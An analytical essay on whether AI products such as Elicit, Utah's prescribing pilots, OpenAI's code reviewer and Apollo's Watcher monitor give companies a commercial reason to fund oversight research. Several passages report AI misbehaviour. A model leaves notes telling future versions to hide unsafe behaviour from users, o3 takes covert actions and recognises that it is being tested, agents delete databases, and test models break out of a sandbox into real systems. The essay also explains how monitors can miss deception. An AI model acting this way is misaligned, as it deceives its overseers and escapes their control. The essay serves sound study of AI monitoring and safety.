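Eric Ho thought a company selling automated talk therapy would have to do research on scalable oversight. The same reasoning applies to any AI product whose customers can't easily tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, if having an expert check every answer would cancel out most of what the product saves.

Suppose a task takes a professional an hour, and checking an AI's version takes 50 minutes. A customer who checks every answer saves only 10 minutes per task. One who checks a tenth of them saves 55 minutes on average, but uses the rest unchecked. A company can make its product more valuable by making checks faster or by giving customers good evidence that they can safely check fewer answers.

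### Elicit and factored cognition

Elicit's research assistant finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Its users' reputations depend on the claims they make, so an answer that sounds right but is wrong could harm them.

Elicit began at Ought, a nonprofit research lab. In 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, transferred most of its staff there and kept a share of the business (Ought, 2023). An independent board that included Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback, approved the sale. Ought expected Elicit to raise more money as a company than as part of a nonprofit. Elicit raised $9 million that year and had more than 200,000 monthly users, but neither figure measures how much customers pay.

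Ought's main idea was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small tasks that people can check one at a time. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether vitamin D prevents falls in people over 65. A chatbot might answer that it reduces falls by 12%, and the researcher would have to redo the work to find out if that was right. A system that uses factored cognition would do something like this:

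1. Turn the question into criteria. A paper must report a randomised trial, its participants must be over 65, and it must count falls.
2. Search for papers that might qualify.
3. Compare each abstract with each criterion, and discard the papers that clearly fail.
4. Read the remaining papers in full and apply the criteria again, recording a reason and a supporting quotation for each decision.
5. Extract the number of people who fell in each group.
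6. Combine the numbers into an answer.

A researcher who doubts that a trial belongs in the review can read the quotation in a few seconds. Ought hoped that the same approach would help people supervise much more capable systems. A person might be able to check every step of an argument even if they can't judge its conclusion directly.

### How accurate is Elicit?

Because the steps are separate, Elicit can test each one. *Evaluating Elicit's Systematic Literature Review Capabilities* (Prasad, 2026) compared Elicit's results with 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence. Elicit scored 95% on finding the relevant papers, 97% on screening abstracts, 99% on screening full papers and 96% on extracting data. Elicit also reports that its abstract screening rejects 93% of irrelevant papers and its full-text screening rejects 70%.

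Small errors add up over several steps. Imagine that 100 relevant papers exist, and that the search returns 2,000 papers, including 95 of the relevant ones. At Elicit's reported rates, this is what would remain:

| After this step | Relevant papers | Irrelevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 95 | 1,905 |
| Abstract screening | 92 | 133 |
| Full-text screening | 92 | 40 |

The researcher now has 132 papers to check instead of 2,000, and can remove the 40 irrelevant ones by reading them. The eight missing papers are harder to find, because five never appeared in the search results and three are among almost 1,800 rejected abstracts. Factored cognition lets the researcher check any of those rejections, but it doesn't identify the three that were mistaken.

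*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference poster, gives nearly identical figures for full-text screening and data extraction. It reports that about one in five of the papers that passed full-text screening should have failed. These tests used published reviews, some of which the language models may have seen during training.

A university study, *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (2025), compared Elicit with human reviewers on 602 pieces of data from 43 studies about psychology and skin disease. Elicit got 81.4% right and the humans got 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The humans also scored well below the 96% from Elicit's own test, so the material was probably harder or the scoring stricter.

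### Does Elicit still need the method?

The original plan for Elicit was to use small models for simple tasks, so that nobody had to trust a powerful system with the whole question. Elicit now chooses among the most powerful models available. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data better than competing models and wrote reports with fewer hallucinations.

Elicit has kept the separate steps, though, and seems to think they still matter. In a June 2026 post that Elicit shared, co-founder Jungwon Byun wrote that the company had built its own programming language for reasoning "because LLMs break at scale". This is a reason to divide up large jobs even when the models are good at small ones.

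Customers may also want the steps themselves. Systematic reviewers have to report how many papers they excluded and why, and two people usually screen the papers independently. Elicit can act as one of the two screeners. A better model that produced only a finished report would not meet this need, however accurate the report was.

Elicit's revenue probably depends on a process that people can check, but it's less clear that it depends on new oversight research. Elicit can improve its product by switching to a better model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and competitors can copy a feature that records quotations and reasons.

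The research has also become more commercial. Ought released a tutorial on factored cognition and a free tool for inspecting each step of a program built from language models, both of which other researchers could use. Elicit's accuracy tests help customers decide how far to trust the product, but they don't test whether factored cognition achieves its original purpose of letting people supervise systems that understand a subject better than they do.

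### Utah's acne prescriptions

Companies can also spend less on checking by starting with full human review and gradually reducing it. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The app scores the patient's acne from photographs, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to choose from eight creams and gels.

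HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review for an AI app that prescribes acne medication. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the pharmacy gets them. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

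To reach the next stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug at all.

Nolla charges about $5 a month for the app. If a physician costs $200 an hour and spends three minutes on a prescription, each review costs $10, or two months of subscription. Two physicians review every prescription in the first stage, which would raise the cost to $20. If one physician checked one prescription in ten, the average cost per prescription would fall to $1. Full review would still be much cheaper for patients than a dermatologist's visit, which costs $150 to $300, but Nolla would have to charge more than $5 a month or make its money elsewhere.

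### What a sample can prove

Suppose the app makes a serious mistake in a proportion p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that a reviewer sees no mistakes in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which a clean record over n cases would have a 5% chance. For large n, this is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean record would be less likely.

| What reviewers found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
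|---|---|
| No errors in 100 cases | 3.0% |
| No errors in 500 cases | 0.6% |
| 5 errors in 100 cases | 10.2% |

Utah's rule allows the result in the last row, so an app that disagreed with the physicians five times in the first 100 cases could advance even though its true rate of disagreement might be 10%. Most of these disagreements would probably be harmless. Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* reports Nolla's claim that clinicians approve more than 97% of its prescriptions and make only minor adjustments to the rest.

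The rule on hard stops tests very little if few patients have one, even though it sounds much stricter. If 2% do, the first stage would include about two such patients, and an app that missed half of all hard stops would have a 25% chance of catching both. Even a perfect record over 500 patients would cover only about ten hard stops, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

Monthly samples are also slow to reveal a new problem. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a faulty update caused ten serious errors, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in pilots like this becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, worries that companies may change a system substantially after regulators have accepted it.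 The earlier results would then describe an older version of the system.

Utah has other protections. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and patients can message a physician at any time. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm the AI causes. Acne creams are also a sensible place to start because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

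None of this requires Nolla to do oversight research. It says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and if its 97% figure is accurate, it can already meet the 95% standard. A better way of checking prescriptions wouldn't get it through the stages faster, since the rules are based on agreement with physicians. Liability gives Nolla a reason to prevent expensive mistakes, but ordinary testing may be enough for creams and gels.

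### When the reviewer can't recognise a mistake

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise only a proportion d, a clean record of n cases gives an upper bound of roughly

3/(n·d)

If reviewers find no mistakes in 500 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6% if they notice every mistake, 1.2% if they notice half, and 6% if they notice a tenth. Checking more cases can make up for mistakes that reviewers sometimes miss, but if they can't recognise a certain kind of mistake at all, no number of clean reviews can show how common it is.

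An earlier Utah pilot shows how a competent reviewer can end up in this position. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, and physicians reviewed all of its recommendations in the first stage. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The reviewers agreed with 91% of the renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the others. They thought 31% of the referred cases didn't need a physician.

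But the reviewers judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, a physician could approve the renewal in good faith and the results would count it as a success. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a related concern when it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, so a decision that looks correct at review can turn out badly much later. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

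Agreement with physicians would also be a poor measure of an AI that outperformed them, because each case where the AI was right and the physicians were wrong would count as an error.

AI safety research has the same difficulty. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that some alignment research is conceptual, and that having people think about it is a comparatively weak way to evaluate it. A researcher can check whether a new training method raises a score, but can't check in the same way whether an argument about future systems is sound. The essay's hope is that AI systems can first automate the experimental work, including experiments on oversight, and that the results will help people evaluate the rest.

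### Automated therapy in practice

Therapy seems to combine all these difficulties. A client may like a therapist who doesn't help them, and the effects of bad advice may take months to appear.

Two mental-health companies that made agreements with Utah avoided the problem by limiting what their products do. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat* describes the conditions for ElizaChat's teen mental-wellness app. The company must refer severe cases to trusted adults. If the app engages in conversations that legally require a licensed therapist, the company has 30 days to fix the violation. ElizaChat therefore has a legal reason to keep its product from becoming the automated therapist that Ho described.

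Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. The Utah Department of Commerce set higher standards for these renewals than it did for acne. Physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They then review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

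These are sensible precautions, but they rely on restricting the task, referring difficult cases to people and counting agreement. Two companies in one state can't represent the whole industry, and others may be more ambitious. Still, the experience of these two suggests that companies will often find it cheaper to sell a narrower product than to solve a hard oversight problem. That may be good for patients, but it removes the commercial need for research that Ho was counting on.

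### AI code review

Software is probably the largest market for oversight, because AI agents now write so much code that people can't read it all. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk at a conference run by the research group FAR.AI, Trębacz said that scalable oversight for code aims to make people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

OpenAI built an early AI critic, CriticGPT, in 2024. It influenced later work, but OpenAI designed it for simpler tasks and found it unsuitable for everyday use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes a newer reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code, whereas most earlier reviewers were given little more than the changed lines. With this access, it caught more critical bugs and raised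 fewer false alarms.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every proposed change inside the company. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. OpenAI also had fewer cases of finished code later needing a bug fix. This drop is better evidence of the reviewer's usefulness than the reactions are, since a programmer can like a comment that makes no difference.

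Trębacz and colleagues tested the new reviewer on serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, because nobody has the complete list of bugs needed to calculate the share it catches overall. The new reviewer found a large share of the confirmed bugs even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code. This makes sense because writing a correct program can require a long search, while showing that it is wrong may take only one good test. But a test set of bugs that people have already confirmed can't measure how well a reviewer finds the ones that people miss.

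### Why customers prefer a quieter reviewer

OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore or turn off a tool that wastes their time. It judges the value of a comment roughly like this:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug early saves a customer $500, checking a comment that reports one costs $50, and a false alarm costs another $100 in lost time and trust. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 25% likely to be correct.

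Suppose the same bug would let hackers steal $5,000 from the customer's users, who have no way to recover it. If the reviewer counted the users' losses, the comment would be worth making when the bug had about a 3% chance of being real. A reviewer that served only the customer would stay silent even at 10%. The externality problem therefore also arises in a product that customers are happy to pay for.

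The preference for few false alarms matters even more if an AI deliberately hides a flaw in its code. A well-hidden flaw would raise only a weak suspicion, and a reviewer designed to avoid false alarms leaves weak suspicions out of its report. Customers can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report as many findings as possible, but they would then get more false alarms.

For training new models, OpenAI wants checks that catch as many errors as possible, and it can tolerate false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training check and the customer's reviewer as separate tasks, and warn that a single system for both could fail at both. So some of the work on the commercial reviewer won't transfer to the training check. Deploying the reviewer still helps, because real programmers reveal problems that laboratory tests miss.

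### Can a model review its own code?

Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. If the model doesn't understand a certain kind of bug, it may write that bug and then miss it in review. It could also learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

OpenAI watches for this by comparing how programmers respond to reviews. They made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. That is reasonable, but the gap could also mean that the reviewer is somewhat worse at judging the model's own work, or that people who let Codex write everything pay less attention to comments. When the reviewer had less computing power, its performance also fell faster on the model's code than on people's. Comparing responses to comments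 wouldn't detect a flaw that the reviewer never mentions.

Teams may also treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. As the reviewer improves, this becomes more tempting, and fewer people will know the code well enough to notice when the reviewer is wrong.

OpenAI's system is a partial exception to the earlier claim that no frontier developer has documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. It fits the broad definition of scalable oversight because it helps people use limited attention well. But it doesn't come with an argument for why someone who can't judge the code should trust the result, which protocols such as debate between AI models aim to provide.

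Code review is the best commercial case for oversight research so far. Customers pay for it because they want fewer failures. OpenAI quotes a manager at Datadog, a company that sells software for detecting outages, as valuing preventing incidents above saving time. Better reviews also let customers use, and therefore buy, more AI-written code.

A startup may find it harder to turn this demand into research. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, reported 50% more accurate suggestions after adopting o3, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI has a reason to do the underlying research and can train its models on the results, while a company that rents those models can stay competitive for some time by upgrading to each new release.

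## Selling monitoring of AI agents

Several companies now sell software meant to stop an AI agent before it does something harmful, such as deleting a customer database. Code can be reviewed after the agent has finished its work, but reviewing a deletion afterward would be too late. One of these companies, Apollo Research, began as a nonprofit project studying scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal.

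### Why Apollo became a company

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and leaving its fiscal sponsor, an organisation that handles money and legal duties for a nonprofit project. It said that demand for its research and model evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and that it expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market (Apollo Research, 2026).

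Apollo set up a product team separate from its researchers. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, but Apollo didn't disclose the amount. Donors still pay for part of the research and governance work, and Apollo reserves some board seats for directors who can put the mission first. Apollo's research therefore doesn't yet depend on sales of its product, Watcher.

### What Watcher does

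Watcher monitors coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When it launched in February 2026, it analysed their actions and alerted people to problems. It can now also block an action before it happens. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* explains that Watcher compares each action with what the person asked for, gives a reason when it blocks one, and keeps a record for the customer's security team.

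Like OpenAI's own monitoring, Watcher works in stages, with the cheapest checks first. At the rates in Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, this is roughly what happens to 10,000 actions:

1. Fixed rules approve or reject about 5,500 of them immediately. For example, they normally let an agent read a file.
2. A cheap language model checks the other 4,500 and passes on about 600 that might be risky.
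3. A more capable model makes the final decision on those 600.

Watcher blocks fewer than 10 of the 10,000 actions. The language models score each action for severity from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the score at which Watcher intervenes. A bank might choose a lower score than someone building a personal website.

| Score | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Harmless or easy to undo | Running a test |
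| 4–6 | The agent goes beyond its task, but people can recover | Reading team files it doesn't need |
| 7–8 | Serious disruption, or signs that the agent is no longer under control | Restarting a shared service and killing colleagues' work |
| 9–10 | Permanent or catastrophic harm | Destroying live data that nobody can recover |

### How well it works and what it costs

Apollo tested Watcher on 1,965 actions from 900 coding sessions. Most were real sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures of a chosen severity. Watcher caught 92.9% of the failures that scored 8 or higher and blocked none of the harmless actions.

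Watcher caught every failure that scored 9 or 10, so all the misses scored 8. If the test had equal numbers of 8s, 9s and 10s, Watcher missed about 21% of the 8s. Apollo gives an 8 to some ordinary accidents, but also to agents that seem to be deceptive or to be weakening people's control over them. Watcher may therefore be weakest on the failures most relevant to alignment.

Apollo chose the models and thresholds that did best on its own evaluations, so the results are probably somewhat better than Watcher would achieve on new cases. Language models assigned most of the severity scores, though Apollo checked their scoring against more than 100 actions that a researcher had scored by hand.

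Watcher adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running an agent. A company that spends $1 million a year on coding agents might pay another $40,000 for monitoring. If a serious accident would cost the company $500,000 and Watcher would prevent 90% of such accidents, it pays for itself when the chance of an accident is above about 9% a year. Few companies know how likely such an accident is. Apollo says security buyers find it hard to judge whether monitoring is worth the money because the cost of an accident is difficult to estimate, and it is working on better estimates.

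The basic version of Watcher is free, and businesses have to contact Apollo about an enterprise version, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. Apollo's announcements name one commercial partner, the networking company Tailscale, but they don't name any paying customers or give a revenue figure. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes connecting Watcher to Tailscale's Aperture, which collects the records of all the agents in an organisation. The connection gives Watcher a way to reach businesses, but it doesn't show that they will pay for it.

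### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defines an "AGI safety product" as one that is profitable and also makes artificial general intelligence meaningfully safer. Improving the product for customers must also improve the safety of the most advanced systems, so a useful side effect isn't enough. He thinks companies whose products don't meet this requirement are actively harmful, because the need to make money pulls researchers away from more important work.

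The argument depends first on whether work on today's AI systems will carry over to later ones. Hobbhahn expects the systems that automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of today's. They would still be transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models), trained on large amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and in learning after deployment, but doesn't think they will change the basic design.

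If that is right, much of today's monitoring should still work. Even if people can no longer read a future model's reasoning, Hobbhahn expects the model to keep using code and English to operate other systems, and a monitor can check both. Computer security should transfer even better, because it depends mainly on what a system has access to.

People who expect advanced AI to work very differently from today's systems, or who think safety depends on theoretical breakthroughs, should reject the argument. They might still want Watcher to protect their files, but they would have no reason to think that buying it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

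Some of Apollo's own research is a reason for caution. *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that evaluations of current models can't be used to predict what the next generation will do. Apollo therefore made evaluations its second priority, behind studying how changes in training might produce scheming. The case for monitoring is compatible with this, since a monitor can watch a new model even if nobody predicted its behaviour. But in October 2026 Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading, which suggests that monitors will need continued research to stay as good as they are.

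The second condition is transfer in problem space, which Hobbhahn thinks is most likely when one new method would solve both the everyday problem and the dangerous one. For example, a monitor with accurate severity scores could be adapted to look for a new kind of failure. He says that since late 2024 researchers have seen "baby versions" of failures that theorists predicted, and that ordinary users now sometimes run into them too. His example is a coding agent at Replit that deleted a database.

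Hobbhahn's remaining arguments are about what a successful company could do:

- **Market size.** If AI takes over much of the economy, the people supervising it will need safety tools, and the market for them could be a meaningful percentage of the whole economy. Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI systems for supervising other AI will make up at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. But Gartner's category includes software that checks translations for accuracy, so much of this money might have little to do with severe risks.
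- **Real-world data.** Customers' agents fail in ways that researchers wouldn't think to test. A company with many customers sees more of these failures and can test its solutions on a larger scale.
- **Capital for automation.** Hobbhahn wants AI systems to design evaluations, improve monitors and search for weaknesses with little human help. More computing power would then buy more safety research, which is why he wants investors' money. He admits that these systems still need too much human intervention to scale this way.

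The argument about data conflicts with what some customers want. The free version of Watcher sends sessions to Apollo's cloud for scoring, but Apollo also advertises that customers can run Watcher on their own computers so that sensitive records never leave their control. Banks and AI developers probably have some of the most useful records, but they are also the customers most likely to keep them private.

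Hobbhahn also answers the objection that if safety is profitable, people who care about it should leave it to ordinary companies and work on something else. He thinks companies interested only in profit would build worse safety products, and that founders who care about extreme risks can set standards for the rest of the industry. A reader suggested that founders should first build whatever sells, then use the money and staff to work on safety. That plan doesn't require the commercial work to carry over to safety research, but it depends on the founders keeping their original purpose after an unrelated business succeeds.

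### A deleted database and a deceptive model

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a slow web page, and the agent tries to delete the live customer database and start again, which nobody requested and nobody could undo. A monitor has access to the request and the proposed command, and the company can specify in advance which databases are live. If the monitor misses the deletion, the company will soon notice that its customers' data are gone, and Apollo can use the failure as a new test case.

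If a model learns to deceive its developer during training, no single action does obvious damage. The developer may never find out if the monitor misses the deception, and would then have no test case to learn from. OpenAI has already seen an early sign of something similar. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

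OpenAI says its monitor for Codex, Auto-review, isn't meant to protect against scheming. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that hides its intentions may propose actions that look harmless, and recommends adding other methods, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Watcher is designed to detect two kinds of failure that Apollo distinguishes. The first is damage to files and systems, and the second is evidence that the user's wishes no longer guide the agent. For example, if an agent takes major shortcuts in the first ten minutes of a long experiment, the user should trust the rest of the run less, even if nothing has broken yet. Most failures today are of the first kind, but Apollo expects the second to become more common as agents work for longer without supervision. If so, ordinary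 customers will increasingly pay for something close to what alignment researchers want. Apollo's test at severity 8 suggests that Watcher also has the most room to improve at detecting the second kind.

Some of Apollo's data should be useful for detecting both failures and deception. Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes an analysis of tens of thousands of real sessions that identified more than 40 recurring kinds of failure. The session records show what normal work looks like, and a deception monitor needs that baseline to avoid constant false alarms. They are less useful as examples of deception, since successful deception wouldn't be labelled.

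The methods transfer better. Apollo can insert deceptive behaviour into a real session just as it inserts a deletion, although this tests only the kinds of deception its researchers have imagined. Its experiments also produced general lessons that would help an AI developer monitor agents inside its own company. Monitors usually did better when they saw more of a session, but leaving out the results of the agent's commands saved a lot of money and reduced accuracy only slightly. Shortening the monitor's instructions always made it perform worse.

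Apollo's staff are now working on the severe risk directly. In November 2026 it agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, they will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage the models to work against their developers.
2. Thorough testing doesn't bring out such behaviour.
3. The models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

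Experience with Watcher should help with the last two claims, which are about finding rare misbehaviour in records of real work and knowing how much a monitor misses. The first claim requires OpenAI's training data and unfinished versions of its models, which no ordinary Watcher customer could provide, so Apollo has to rely on what it learned from research on scheming.

Before Apollo had a product to sell, it did some of this research with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained an older model, o3, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of the drop may have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested. A developer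 worried about scheming needs to know whether that happened, but a business can protect its database without knowing.

The transfer is therefore partial and runs mostly from research to product. Apollo's work on scheming helped it decide what Watcher should look for, but there is less evidence so far that selling Watcher has taught Apollo anything about scheming.

### Does monitoring speed up AI?

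A reader who was considering building monitors objected that a good monitor could increase sales of AI agents, since businesses might use AI less if they couldn't trust it. Higher sales would make developing more powerful models more profitable and attract more investment.

Companies that make monitors advertise that they speed up work. Apollo says good security tools should make engineers faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users of Claude Code's built-in monitor complete about 25% more code changes. These users may have been more productive to begin with, but they also spend less time approving actions. At OpenAI, Codex stops to ask a person for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

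Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors would probably make AI more useful to customers. But he thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, because AI companies already have hundreds of people working on that full-time. He saw very little harm in programmers outside those companies writing code faster, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk.

This is a better answer to the worry about technology than to the worry about money. If a customer that spends $1 million a year on agents trusted the agents enough to spend 25% more, their developers would receive another $250,000. They could use it to train larger models even if Apollo had given them no technical ideas. The reader made a similar point in response, and Hobbhahn didn't answer it in his first reply.

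A stronger reply is that Anthropic and OpenAI now provide monitors themselves, so customers would use more agents whether or not Apollo existed. Watcher therefore probably does little to speed up AI development. But as with Christiano's defence of human feedback, this argument also reduces the credit Apollo can claim for the benefits of monitoring.

### Competing with free monitors

In August 2026 Anthropic made its monitor, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and stopped charging those customers for the extra computing it uses. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. OpenAI includes a monitor called Auto-review in Codex and has published the monitor's code. Auto-review caught 90.3% of test cases in which an agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't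 asked for.

These figures can't show whether Watcher is better, because each company used its own test. Without a common test, many customers will probably keep the monitor that came with their agent. Watcher also depends on its competitors, because by default it uses one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

Apollo has helped improve a competing product, Claude Code's auto mode. In a two-week project, Apollo tested auto mode with simulated attacks, and Anthropic used the findings to reduce the share it missed from 12% to 7%. This may have prevented more accidents than Watcher has, since far more people use Claude Code. But improving a free monitor also gives customers less reason to pay for another one.

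Independent monitoring companies are competing for the same customers. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that the startup investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies that help businesses track what their AI systems do. One of them, Respan, has ten employees and more than 100 customers, according to Y Combinator.

Security companies have more money and existing relationships with buyers. Alice (2026), which sells real-time monitoring among other products, raised $140 million in August and says its annual recurring revenue is approaching $100 million. It employs more than 150 researchers. Gray Swan (2026), which grew out of safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May. It has more than 20 customers, and its protection is built into Snowflake's platform.

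These companies show that businesses will pay for AI security and that the money can support a lot of research. But Alice's expertise comes from years of tracking fraud, extremism and other abuse by people. That experience helps against someone who tries to manipulate an agent, but it is less clear whether it helps against an agent that develops a harmful goal by itself.

Some customers may decide they need less AI monitoring. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison trusts a sandbox, which strictly limits the files and websites an agent can reach, much more than a monitor whose decisions are hard to predict. Inc. Russia reports that even the head of Tailscale, Apollo's partner, thinks businesses should control agents' access by the same principles as people's.

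A sandbox can greatly reduce the number of actions that need checking. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused seven. But some agents need access to important systems to do their jobs. If an agent has permission to edit a database, access controls alone won't block an edit the user didn't want, so a monitor is still useful.

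Watcher's clearest advantage is that it works with agents from several developers. A company that uses Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can apply one set of rules to all of them and keep the records in one place. Because Watcher's maker doesn't sell the agents, it also has less reason to play down their failures.

Neither advantage requires Apollo to keep studying scheming. Apollo says Watcher improves automatically as the underlying language models get better, so Apollo, like CodeRabbit, could probably rely on new models to improve its product for a while. A rival without a scheming research team could do the same.

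## Selling audits, certificates and insurance

Some companies sell evidence about other companies' AI systems. ElevenLabs, which provides AI voice agents for customer support and sales, bought such evidence in early 2026. Its customers worried about what would happen if an agent gave a caller wrong information. ElevenLabs put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, earned a certificate, and used it to get insurance, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is the startup behind the certificate.

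Assurance usually earns money in four steps. A buyer, insurer or government wants evidence before it will accept a system. A standard defines what counts as evidence, and a tester produces it. The result affects a price, such as the insurance premium or what customers will pay for the product. Research is part of this process only if the tester can't produce acceptable evidence without it.

### Testing models for their developers

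The largest AI developers pay outside firms to attack their models before release. One of these firms, Irregular, builds closed environments in which an unreleased model can try to hack simulated systems. Its work has influenced the testing of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that Irregular's test environments weren't closed. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had reached the internet and broken into real systems. Irregular blamed its own incorrect network setting combined with a particular setup in its customers' software.

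In August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular declined to answer. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, later reported that Irregular had told four labs about the problem in late July. The fourth was Google, which had not yet gone public when Martin asked. Each lab chose when to disclose the problem publicly.

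Irregular doesn't seem to have lost any business over the mistake. By late September it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, up from $450 million a year earlier. Co-founder Omer Nevo said its work with the leading labs had deepened (Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*). The labs may have reasonably decided that the error was easy to fix and partly their own. But if customers stay after a failure this serious, fear of losing them won't do much to keep testers careful.

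Gray Swan, the security company from Carnegie Mellon, runs contests in which about 15,000 security specialists try to make models misbehave. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes an engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Gray Swan uses data from the contests to train two products: Shade, an AI agent that keeps attacking a customer's system to find weaknesses, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful requests and answers.

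Gray Swan has to keep doing research to find new weaknesses, because nobody will pay to hear about one that the developer has already fixed. But its expertise, like that of the security company Alice, is mainly in stopping people from manipulating a model, for example into revealing medical records.

Gray Swan says that 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks and safeguards, cite its work. OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A reader can't tell from a system card alone whether these ties make Gray Swan more lenient when it tests OpenAI's models.

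### When a developer buys the tester

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a startup whose tools test language models and agents for weaknesses. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use the tools, according to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to keep the existing versions open source.

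Red Hat, which sells business software, has bought Chatterbox Labs, which tests AI models, and plans to make its technology open source over time. In Phoronix's *Red Hat Acquires Another AI Company*, Red Hat calls safety testing "table stakes", meaning customers now expect it as part of any platform.

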